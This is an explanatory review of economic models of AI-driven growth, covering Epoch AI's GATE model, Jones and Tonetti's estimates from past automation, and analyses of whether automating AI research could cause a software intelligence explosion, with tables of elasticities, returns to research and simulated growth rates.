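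The last add-on prevents workers from changing tasks at all. At 40 percent automation, this lowers the ceiling on effective labour from 3.7 to 2.2 times its level without automation. Epoch AI says that this assumption and the default, in which workers change jobs instantly, are both unrealistic extremes, and that the truth should lie between them.

Potlogea and Ho compare the 12 percent growth at 40 percent automation with the fastest growth in East Asia during the twentieth century. They report only the combined effect of the add-ons on growth, so it isn't clear how much of the slowdown comes from lower investment and how much from workers staying put.

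The GATE paper expresses reluctance to add more constraints to the model. Each new one would make the results look more reasonable, but would also build more of the researchers' expected answer into the model. For the same reason, the default version leaves out the add-ons.

### Stronger bottlenecks

Potlogea and Ho conclude that bottlenecks restrain growth less than they had expected. They say that even much stronger bottlenecks typically don't prevent a large acceleration, but they give no growth rates for those simulations. They refer to an appendix of the *GATE* paper, which explains the choice of ρ but reports no simulations with other values.

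The strongest bottlenecks that users can select have a ρ of −5, or an elasticity of about 0.17. Under the ceiling formula, going from 10 to 50 percent automation can then multiply effective labour by at most 2.0, compared with 4.4 at the default value. If this took five years and other capital kept pace, growth would average at most 15 percent a year with the strongest bottlenecks and 35 percent with the default. Stronger bottlenecks could therefore considerably raise the share of tasks AI must do before growth passes 20 or 30 percent.

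Bottlenecks can't prevent very fast growth altogether in this model, because Epoch AI assumes that enough computing power eventually automates every task. Once no tasks are left to humans, human labor can't limit output, however low the elasticity of substitution between tasks. So the finding that bottlenecks are weak depends partly on the assumption that they are temporary.

The model also leaves out bottlenecks from consumer demand. It has only one final product, so households can't spend a growing share of their income on services that are hard to automate, as Luk suggests they might. A reader commenting on the blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* argues that growth economists usually mean something like this by Baumol effects, and that the model's structure excludes it. The *GATE* paper lists additions that could strengthen its bottlenecks, including links between products that are easy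 to automate and those that are hard to automate.

### 23 percent growth in 2027

In GATE's default simulation, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin put the probability at around one in a thousand.

Their serious objection is that growth in world output is an average over everything people produce. Much of that output comes from activities such as mining by hand or cleaning. Either these would have to become more productive too, or other sectors would have to grow even faster to compensate. Fradkin adds that housing, politics and medical trials would be hard to speed up within two years. The simulation includes costs for expanding capital quickly, but in it software can take over physical work without robots as soon as it has enough training.

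Fradkin also gives an example of automation that adds little to output. AI can now transcribe the podcast, but without AI the podcast probably wouldn't have a transcript. Counting transcription as a task people used to do would overstate the labour that AI has saved.

Epoch AI says the simulations show what would happen under a given set of assumptions and are not its forecasts. It recommends using them to study general patterns because the numbers are much less reliable. The program that searches for the best investment path can also get stuck on a poor one, so Epoch AI advises users who see an odd result to change the settings slightly and check whether it still holds. An Epoch AI researcher writes in *How close is AI to taking my job* that the model has more than forty parameters and calls the search method "clunky".

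### 25 trillion dollars of AI investment

The planner's AI budget is even less realistic. In the default simulation, the optimal AI investment in 2025 is 25 trillion dollars, or 24 percent of world output. According to the paper's appendix, the world saves about 27 percent of its output, so AI would need nearly all the money that now goes into investment of any kind. The announcement of *GATE* had already acknowledged that a similar figure, nearly 20 trillion dollars a year, was unrealistic.

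Actual investment has grown quickly but remains far smaller. Epoch AI estimated that major companies spent about 200 billion dollars on AI computing in 2024. For 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about 725 billion dollars of capital spending (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Even if all of it went to AI, the planner's budget for 2025 would be 34 times as large. Other companies and governments would have to spend many times as much as these four to close the gap.

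Potlogea and Ho explain the planner's choice by the value of the work AI could take over. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation were worth that much annually, achieving it six months sooner would be worth $25 trillion, before discounting. Spending enormous sums early can therefore be worthwhile even if it brings full automation forward only slightly.

That reasoning holds only if the planner is confident that automation will arrive and counts everybody's gains. A company that builds a data centre keeps only part of the gains, can't be sure which tasks AI will learn, and must persuade lenders to finance it. The add-ons represent some of these limits, but the planner invests about 15 percent of world output even with doubts about both research and automation.

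Potlogea and Ho suggest several other explanations for the gap. Investors may expect governments to restrict AI or tax unusually high profits, or they may worry about the cost of automating physical work. They may also dislike unfamiliar risks, expect the future to resemble the past, or follow other investors. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't tell which explanation matters most, but they treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They add that this conclusion must be weighed against the harm AI development might do.

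The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt the growth rates. Without trillions of dollars of early investment, training compute would grow more slowly, AI would take longer to automate 30 percent of tasks, and growth at that point would be lower, as in the calculation with ten years instead of two. The add-ons only partly test this, because investment remains very high even with all of them switched on.

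### Criticism from economists and AI forecasters

Epoch AI published reviews of the GATE paper on its website from people with quite different expectations about AI. One reviewer, the economist Ben Golub, recommends the paper to anyone interested in the macroeconomics of AI. He praises its distinction between software, which improves all existing hardware at once, and chip designs, which improve only new hardware. He also thinks the paper takes bottlenecks more seriously than many technology leaders do.

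His main criticism is that the elasticity of substitution never changes. An AI system might at first do routine work that makes experienced employees more productive, then later supervise or replace them. He suspects that many of the results would change if the elasticity varied over time or between parts of the economy. He would also like to see the effects of taxes, subsidies and new tasks for humans. He questions the assumption that markets invest too little in AI research, because companies that don't receive all the benefits of their research also don't bear all the harm, such as the harm from losing control of weapons.

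Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk and forecasts AI progress, finds the model too conservative. He thinks its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that works much faster or better than people. He was unsure how it accounts for AI speeding up research, or for very advanced AI building chip factories in new ways. When he ran the most aggressive preset scenario, meant to represent the 95th percentile, it was much slower than the outcome he considers most typical. He spent about three hours on the review and skipped or skimmed some sections.

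His concern about research matches a limitation acknowledged in the paper. In the model, money drives research on chips and software, and AI does not take over research tasks the way it takes over production tasks. Potlogea and Ho note that some AI researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves without needing many more chips or a much larger economy. The model can produce such rapid software progress only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000 percent a year.

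Other critics think the model leaves out too many obstacles. Mowshowitz (2025), in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, worries that the model omits regulatory, legal and social barriers, and so misses the questions that matter most if AI doesn't advance explosively. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that it has no separate stage for firms to gradually adopt new technology, no robots, and no companies with market power. A company that dominated the market might restrict the supply of AI labour to keep its price high, which would slow the growth of output.

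The default simulation omits slow adoption and a shortage of robots, which would slow growth most in the first few years, when simulated growth is already above 20 percent. It also omits automated research, which would raise growth more as AI became able to do most of a researcher's job. An economy could therefore grow more slowly than in the simulation at 30 percent automation and faster at 90 percent.

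Potlogea and Ho conclude that people should be optimistic about AI's effect on growth but only moderately confident. They put the probability that growth will exceed 30 percent a year by the end of the century between 1 and 99 percent. They find it hard to understand economists who confidently expect little effect. But many of those economists doubt that AI will soon be able to do a large share of tasks, or that firms will adopt it quickly. In *GATE*, enough computing power automates every task and firms adopt AI instantly, so the simulations aren't evidence against those doubts.

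## What past automation suggests about future growth

In *GATE*, the link between computing power and automation rests on very little evidence. Jones and Tonetti instead base the speed of automation on American history. They estimate how much past growth came from machines taking over tasks, then use the result to simulate the future. In the March 2026 version of their paper, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. By their count, machines already do about 80 percent of all tasks, so the speed of automation matters more in their model than the share of tasks automated.

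### Why switching to a machine adds nothing at first

In the model, either a person or a machine can do each task. Productivity grows when machines get better at their tasks, when workers get better at theirs, or when something else improves, such as the quality of products. Handing a worker's task to a machine adds nothing further to productivity at the moment of the switch.

Suppose a worker does a task for 20 dollars, and a machine could do it for 25. The machine's cost falls by 3.6 percent a year, and the worker's stays the same. A firm that minimizes costs switches after about six years, when both cost 20 dollars, so it saves nothing at first. Ten years later, the machine does the task for 14 dollars. All of the saving comes from moving the task to a machine whose cost keeps falling.

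Jones and Tonetti therefore write productivity growth as

*productivity growth = baseline + capital share × gap*

The baseline is the improvement in workers plus the improvement from other sources. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than workers do at theirs. It counts in proportion to capital's share of income, because that share of costs goes to tasks machines do.

The immediate gain from automating a task is zero only if machines get cheaper gradually. If a new AI system could suddenly do a task for a tenth of the worker's wage, the firm would gain at once, and the historical accounting would leave out that gain.

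### How much faster machines improved than workers

Nobody measures the gap directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks makes labour about 1.43 percent more productive, because people then concentrate on the tasks that are left.

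In American private business, the automation rate averaged 1.7 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. That alone would raise labour's productivity by 2.4 percent a year, slightly more than the 2.3 percent in the data, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent a year without automation. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, so faster-improving machines must have supplied about 1.3 points. Dividing that by capital's share of 0.35 implies that machines improved faster than the baseline by roughly 3.6 points a year.

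The gap is a minimum if firms tend to automate the tasks that take the most labour. Jones and Tonetti have not tested this assumption, but they defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

The baseline could be near zero even though people today are better educated than in 1950, because the official statistics count education separately, as a better quality of labour. Jones and Tonetti guess that, without a computer, a graduate today would not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

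| Sector | Remaining tasks automated per year | Gap between machines and workers | Productivity growth lost by freezing automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software publishing | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

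The last column comes from a thought experiment in which machines improve as they actually did, but firms can use them only for tasks that machines already did in 1950 (1987 for the last four sectors). In private business, those machines would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 35 percent in 1950 to almost nothing in 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent as it did. Further improvements would then barely have mattered, and the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

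The exercise assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same rate even if the machines could not take over any new work. They might well have worked on something else. The result also depends on how long the freeze lasts, which is the main reason the 1987 sectors lose less. Agriculture loses less because capital already made up a large share of its costs and its gap was the smallest.

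### Growth if AI continues the historical pattern

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti assume the economy spends a constant share of output on research, which improves machines a lot and workers a little. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They set the elasticity of substitution at 0.3 and population growth at 1 percent a year.

The model has three variants. In the first, machines eventually do every task. In the second, 3 percent of tasks always need people. In the third, the share of tasks done by people falls toward zero but never reaches it. The results of the three variants hardly differ for the next 75 years.

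| Year | Growth of income per person | Income compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2.2% | 3% higher |
| 2060 | 2.5% | 13% higher |
| 2080 | 2.9% | 35% higher |

The paper's introduction gives a growth rate of 2.5 percent by 2075, but the labels on its growth chart, when matched to the income gains in the text, show growth reaching that rate in about 2060. The difference is too small to change the conclusion. If machines kept taking over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year, they would do about 92 percent of all tasks by 2075.

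Part of even this modest acceleration comes from an assumption about productivity growth from other sources. The model fits the past only if that growth is −0.6 percent a year, and Jones and Tonetti assume it slowly rises to zero. Once complete, that change alone would add 0.6 percentage points to growth, more than the whole rise from 2.0 to 2.5 percent.

Whether growth ever passes 20 or 30 percent a year depends on the variant. If machines eventually do everything, it passes both, but only after 2100. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth in income per person eventually drops to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which workers improve. If human tasks dwindle, growth in income per person climbs toward 19 percent. Population growth then brings growth in total output to about 20 percent, but never to 30.

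### Growth if every industry automates like computers

In the other simulation, the gap between machines and workers in every sector is 9.5 points, the same as in the computer sector, and machines start by taking over about 4 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Growth in income per person starts at 4.2 percent instead of 2 percent, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

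Jones (2026) showed a faster version, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk to Stanford business school alumni in May. Neither version includes dates for 20 or 30 percent growth, but fitting the hyperbolic growth equation to the published figures gives rough estimates.

| | March 2026 version | May 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 4.2% | 4.7% |
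| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Growth passes 20% (calculated) | About 2050 | About 2045 |
| Growth passes 30% (calculated) | About 2054 | About 2048 |

The automated share at those dates can be estimated from the rise in income. In the March version, machines do about 96 percent of all tasks when growth passes 20 percent, and about 98 percent when it passes 30 percent. At those points, they have taken over about 80 percent and nearly 90 percent, respectively, of the tasks people still did in 2023. In *GATE*, growth passes 20 percent after AI has taken over only about 22 percent of the tasks people did at the start, mostly because the model reaches that point within a few years.

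In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the share of tasks that machines do is by itself a poor predictor of growth. In the computer version, machines do a little over 90 percent of tasks around 2040, when income per person is growing by nearly 10 percent a year. In the historical version, they reach the same share in the 2070s, but income per person is then growing by less than 3 percent a year.

The computer version of the simulation is less extreme than its name suggests, because it borrows only the computer industry's pace of automation and the gap between how fast machines and workers improve. Productivity in the industry grew by 12.8 percent a year, but as much as 9 points of that was baseline growth unrelated to this gap. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect something in between.

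### A threshold for the speed of automation

Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback in one number, Φ. If output rises by one percent, the extra research and automation eventually raise it by another Φ percent. Growth is hyperbolic if Φ is above 1, just as it is when the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition is above 1. In the variant where human tasks dwindle, Φ is 0.95 for the historical pattern and 2.06 for the computer version. They also give an approximation:

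*Φ ≈ (workers' improvement + automation rate / (1−σ)) / output growth*

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. Workers improve by 0.5 percent a year and total output initially grows by 3 percent, so we can solve the approximation for the automation rate at which Φ reaches 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Share of remaining tasks automated per year at which Φ reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0% |
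| 0.3 | 1.75% |
| 0.5 | 1.25% |
| 0.61 (*GATE*'s default) | 1.0% |

The historical rate of 1.7 percent is almost exactly on the line at an elasticity of 0.3, so the long-run result for the historical pattern is fragile. A Φ of 0.97 instead of 0.95 would raise long-run growth from 19 to 32 percent a year. Φ also depends on where capital's share of income settles. Jones and Tonetti use about 36 percent. At 42 percent, the actual share in 2023, Φ would be about 1.16 and growth would eventually be hyperbolic. (The value the paper prints for one parameter implies 41 percent, though the simulated share does settle near 36.)

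Output over the next few decades is much less sensitive. An earlier calibration, in Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 conference slides *Past Automation and Future AI*, used an elasticity of 0.5. That put Φ at 1.40, well past the threshold for hyperbolic growth, but output was only 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 percent above by 2060. By a rough formula in the slides, income would take 178 years to become infinite. When growth starts this slowly, crossing the threshold changes little within a lifetime.

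### Evidence on the elasticity of substitution

Economists have no direct estimate of how easily one task replaces another across the economy, but they have many estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti treat these as an upper limit on how easily tasks replace each other, because firms can also replace labour with capital by automating whole tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than tasks are.

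Jones and Tonetti cite three sources. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) reviewed published estimates and arrived at a mean of 0.3, while Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) estimate values between 0.5 and 0.7. Alwyn Young (2025), who allows for capital, labour and the goods that industries buy from each other, finds 0.4 to 0.5. Young also finds that the productivity of capital has been falling, and Jones and Tonetti find that it fell by 1 percent a year in private business. Automation could explain this decline even if machines keep getting better, because it spreads them over more and more tasks.

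If they are right about the upper limit, *GATE*'s default of about 0.61 is too high on two of the three estimates and would be possible only near the top of Oberfield and Raval's range.

Income from computers is further evidence that the elasticity is below one. Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3 percent. If the elasticity were above one, the fall in the price of computing should have raised that share.

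None of this evidence settles whether the elasticity is 0.2 or 0.6, and the answer matters a great deal for one-off gains. Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks. Their formula is the earlier ceiling for people who can't change tasks, with a share of costs in place of a share of tasks:

*output gain = (1 / (1 − cost share))^(σ/(1−σ))*

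Software accounts for about 2 percent of output. They put cognitive work at about a third, assuming that it earns half of all pay.

| Elasticity | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% more output | 19% more |
| 0.5 | 2% more | 50% more |
| 0.75 | 6% more | 238% more |

If the gains were spread over ten years, unlimited cognitive work would add less than 2 percentage points to annual growth at an elasticity of 0.3 and about 13 points at 0.75.

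Jones's more recent work assumes stronger bottlenecks. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports a gain of only 19 percent from replacing half of all economic inputs. The formula gives that figure when the elasticity is 0.2. According to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the current version of Jones's paper with Tonetti uses that value.

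### Estimating the automated share with ChatGPT

The automated share is the least certain number in the accounting. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks per sector and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. Averaging across tasks, they put the automated share of private business at 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

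Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". In the January version of the paper, they named the use of ChatGPT as the key weak link in their results. Their slides mention Google's Gemini as a check, but two language models trained on much the same texts may make the same mistakes.

The minimum gap between machines and workers in private business is more sensitive to the automation rate than to the elasticity. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Nearly all productivity growth could then have come from the baseline, and almost none from automation. The minimum gap is 2.2 points at an elasticity of 0.1 and 6.2 points at 0.5.

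The instructions to ChatGPT may also have biased the answer. They required every task to exist both in 1950 and today, and warned against neglecting tasks that are now fully mechanized. The list leaves out work that people have taken up since 1950, such as repairing computers, so it probably overstates the share of work that machines do now.

The model also assumes that the set of tasks never changes. Jones and Tonetti treat a new kind of work as a new way of doing an old task. They tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, but found it much more complicated, with many of the same predictions. If people keep inventing tasks that machines can't do, however, the human share will shrink more slowly than in the simulations, and growth may not accelerate at all. That would fit the past rather well. Growth in American income per person has stayed at about 2 percent a year since 1870,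 through electrification, engines and computers.

### Whether AI will automate faster than earlier machines

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's framework but disagrees about how fast growth will accelerate. The blogger expects robots to match typical workers at general labour by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040 as a result. On this view, energy or other physical limits would then constrain output, rather than the tasks that still need people. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to contain much effect from general-purpose AI.

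They name several jobs they expect people to keep for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at whichever of these jobs economic growth depends on, and that the others won't hold growth back. Its evidence is mostly the research group METR's finding that the length of tasks AI systems can complete is growing rapidly, along with two papers on robot dexterity. METR's tasks are done on a computer, so extending the trend to wiring and nursing is a guess. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

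The historical speed of automation looks harder to defend for cognitive work, and Jones has helped model much faster automation. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, AI goes from doing a small share of today's cognitive work to doing almost half of it by 2030. If cognitive work makes up half of what people do, machines would take over as much as 7 percent of all remaining human tasks a year. That is four times the historical average for private business and well above the computer industry's 4.2 percent.

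## Automating research before the rest of the economy

AI companies could automate most of their own research while people still did most other work. Better AI might then speed up the research that improves it. But faster progress in AI would raise economic growth only if the improved AI also did work outside research.

In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating all software research and nothing else puts growth right at the hyperbolic threshold, so the outcome depends on the return to software research.

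### Why the dividing line is a return of 1

Suppose AI does all software research and the number of chips stays fixed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how a feedback loop follows from the standard research equation. Software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as many AI researchers, so in the notation used earlier the equation becomes

*growth rate of software = constant × S^(λ + φ − 1)*

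*S* is the efficiency of software. Better software makes software improve faster if the return to research, *r* = λ/(1−φ), is above 1. Here λ is the effect of extra research effort, and 1−φ is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows.

Ord points out that this is an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since the number of AI researchers grows in the model but their intelligence doesn't. He treats it as a lower bound because AI could also do research that makes AI more intelligent.

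### Estimates of the return to software research

Over a period of steady progress, the return equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways of estimating this relationship and applied them to several kinds of software. Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated it for computer vision and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these results with a new estimate based mainly on the cost of running AI models. The last column of the table shows what each return would imply if AI did all software research, the number of chips stayed fixed and researchers never duplicated each other's work.

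| Source | Evidence | Return | Range | Speed of progress after software efficiency doubles ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.24 times the initial speed |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.6 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 4.2 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 26 times |

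Small differences in the return lead to very different outcomes. Three of the four ranges include 1, while the range for language models lies entirely above it. An earlier report, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), put the return between 1 and 4 and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

The measure of research input is the weakest part of these estimates. Counting published papers misses ideas from other fields, and counting only a company's own staff and chips misses research done elsewhere. If the uncounted research grew faster than the counted research, the true return would be lower than estimated.

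Tadepalli uses the cost of running models because it determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. The price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about threefold a year, after adjusting for better hardware. Tadepalli averages this with three estimates of progress in training and gets efficiency growth of 92 percent a year, continuously compounded. Dividing that by the 86 percent annual growth in research staff at leading AI companies gives 1.07.

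The four underlying estimates differ widely. The fastest would imply a return of about 1.4. The slowest, which counts only improvements that help small and large models equally, would imply a return of about 0.1.

### Experiments that need computing power

All these returns are calculated as if labour were the only input to research, but AI researchers also run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures indicating that only about 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

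According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a post about the 2024 survey, the simple model overstates the feedback if better software doesn't reduce the computing power that experiments need. An automatically generated forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's post gives numbers for this case. Computing power grew by 130 percent a year, staff by 85 percent and software efficiency by 110 percent, continuously compounded. Computing power accounts for two thirds of research input, so research input as a whole grew by 115 percent a year, for a return of 0.96.

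If AI then replaces the staff but the number of chips stays fixed, only the labour part of research input can grow. One percent better software supplies one percent more AI researchers, which raises research input by a third of a percent and software by another 0.32 percent. The feedback is a third as strong as before, which would reduce the highest return in the table from 1.89 to 0.63, also too low to sustain an acceleration.

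That calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between researchers and computing power. If the two are complements, a fixed stock of chips also limits how fast research can go. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a research note from Forethought, considers an elasticity of about 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) and finds that unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress about 30-fold. The CES formula with equal weights on researchers and chips gives about the same limit, but at an elasticity of 0.5 the limit would be twofold.

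The evidence doesn't settle which elasticity is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The results range from no substitution between researchers and computing power to easy substitution. Researchers might learn more from each experiment, for example by choosing experiments more carefully, but nobody knows how much more.

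A fixed number of chips could also limit the gains from better algorithms. Many past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms advance only as far as the size of training runs allows, so AI eventually stops improving if the number of chips is fixed. They also suggest that algorithms designed for small runs might avoid this limit. Companies may have developed algorithms for large runs because they expected to have more chips every year, and researchers would have a reason to focus on small runs if chips became the scarce input.

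### Steps that cannot run in parallel

Researchers could not test everything at once even with unlimited chips. Trammell gives the example of a model with ten trillion parameters. If each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many even to store. Researchers therefore have to learn from one round of experiments before they choose the next.

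In Trammell's model, a return below 1 still rules out an explosion with a fixed number of chips, but a return above 1 guarantees an explosion only if parallelization technology improves quickly enough.

Ord reaches a related conclusion by looking at generation time, the time it takes to complete one cycle of the feedback loop. If every new AI system takes at least a month to build, capability can't become infinite at a finite date, however large the improvements are. Suppose capability doubles in the first month, quadruples in the second and rises eightfold in the third, with the multiple doubling each month. After six months, capability would be about two million times its starting level but still finite. Growth would be hyperbolic only if the generation time kept shrinking toward zero.

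A minimum generation time could rule out hyperbolic growth without making progress slow. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers. Trammell mentions better judgement about which ideas to pursue and teams of AI systems whose thinking is more varied than that of human teams.

### Research tasks that remain human

Some research tasks may still need people. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much this limits progress for a given research budget. At his starting point, people do half of all research tasks, and machines, from computers to microscopes, account for a third of spending. In his main example, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5.

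| Change | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at their present tasks | 2.25 times |
| Only half of those machine tasks become infinitely productive | 1.44 times |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 25% of human research tasks | 4 times |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 50% of human research tasks | 9 times |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 90% of human research tasks | 225 times |

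Jones defines AI as transformative in a field if it speeds up progress there tenfold, roughly the acceleration that came with the Industrial Revolution. To reach that threshold in this example, machines would have to take over about 53 percent of human research tasks even if they were infinitely productive. If they took over 60 percent, they would need to be about 100 times as productive as today's research machines. If they took over 80 percent, they would need to be only ten times as productive.

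Jones takes the elasticity from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a value of about 0.5 in the typical one. That study looked at differences between people on research teams, so it may not apply to differences between people and machines. Jones also points out that in a minute, a computer can invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at nearly that rate.

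The table shows initial speed-ups, which fade if ideas keep getting harder to find. They also vary by field. AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking. It might speed up particle physics and drug development much less, because experiments are a large part of the work.

### The efficiency and capability conditions

Jones treats the automated share of research as given, while Tadepalli lets it rise as AI improves and asks whether progress can keep accelerating with fixed numbers of researchers and chips. Tadepalli's model separates improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. Efficiency is the amount of research work AI gets out of each unit of computing power on tasks it can do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do.

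Suppose technology improves by one percent. Efficiency then rises by η percent, and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ percent. An explosion occurs if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

*efficiency: λ × η > β*

*capability: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β*

Here β equals 1−φ, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, must be below one. As before, λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work.

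Fast progress on one condition can't make up for slow progress on the other. If only the efficiency condition holds, AI labour becomes abundant, but the remaining human tasks limit research to the ceiling given earlier for an economy with unlimited AI labour, and that ceiling rises too slowly. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do more and more tasks, but companies have to spread the same amount of AI labour over all of them.

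People never disappear from research in this model. An explosion is still possible because their share of tasks keeps shrinking toward zero.

Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives a return that must exceed 1. The efficiency return is 1.07, from the earlier table, so a reduction of about 6 percent would be enough to prevent an explosion. The capability return is 3.45, which is much further above 1 but depends on less direct evidence.

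Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that an AI model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software. The lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's test suggest that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining research work.

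With these figures, software progress alone would automate about 69 percent of the remaining research tasks each year, while the capability condition requires only about 28 percent. But 28 percent is still nearly seven times the 4.2 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the computer industry. The two measures differ, since METR tests whether AI can succeed at a task half the time and Jones and Tonetti count tasks that machines actually do. If laboratories hand work over to AI much more slowly than the horizon grows, the capability condition could fail too.

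To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49 percent depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of simulations, which is a firmer result. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

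The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so research could stall even if both conditions held. It also treats AI with better judgement than the best human researchers only as a gain in efficiency, so an explosion could be more likely than in the simulations.

### A feedback loop at about half the necessary strength

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback from what AI developers report, without modelling individual tasks. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power. That requires

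*return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI from better algorithms > 1*

They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The calculation uses three inputs.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and research effort is assumed to triple too |
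| Index points gained when algorithms become one percent more efficient | 0.065 | The relationship between training compute and index scores |
| Extra research effort per index point | About 9% | A reported fourfold speed-up over a rise of 16 points |

With the first two values, each additional index point must raise research effort by about 15 percent for the acceleration to sustain itself. A rough estimate of the actual increase is 9 percent per point. The estimate assumes no speed-up when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, because studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made software engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey reported with a similarly recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the 15 percent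 threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

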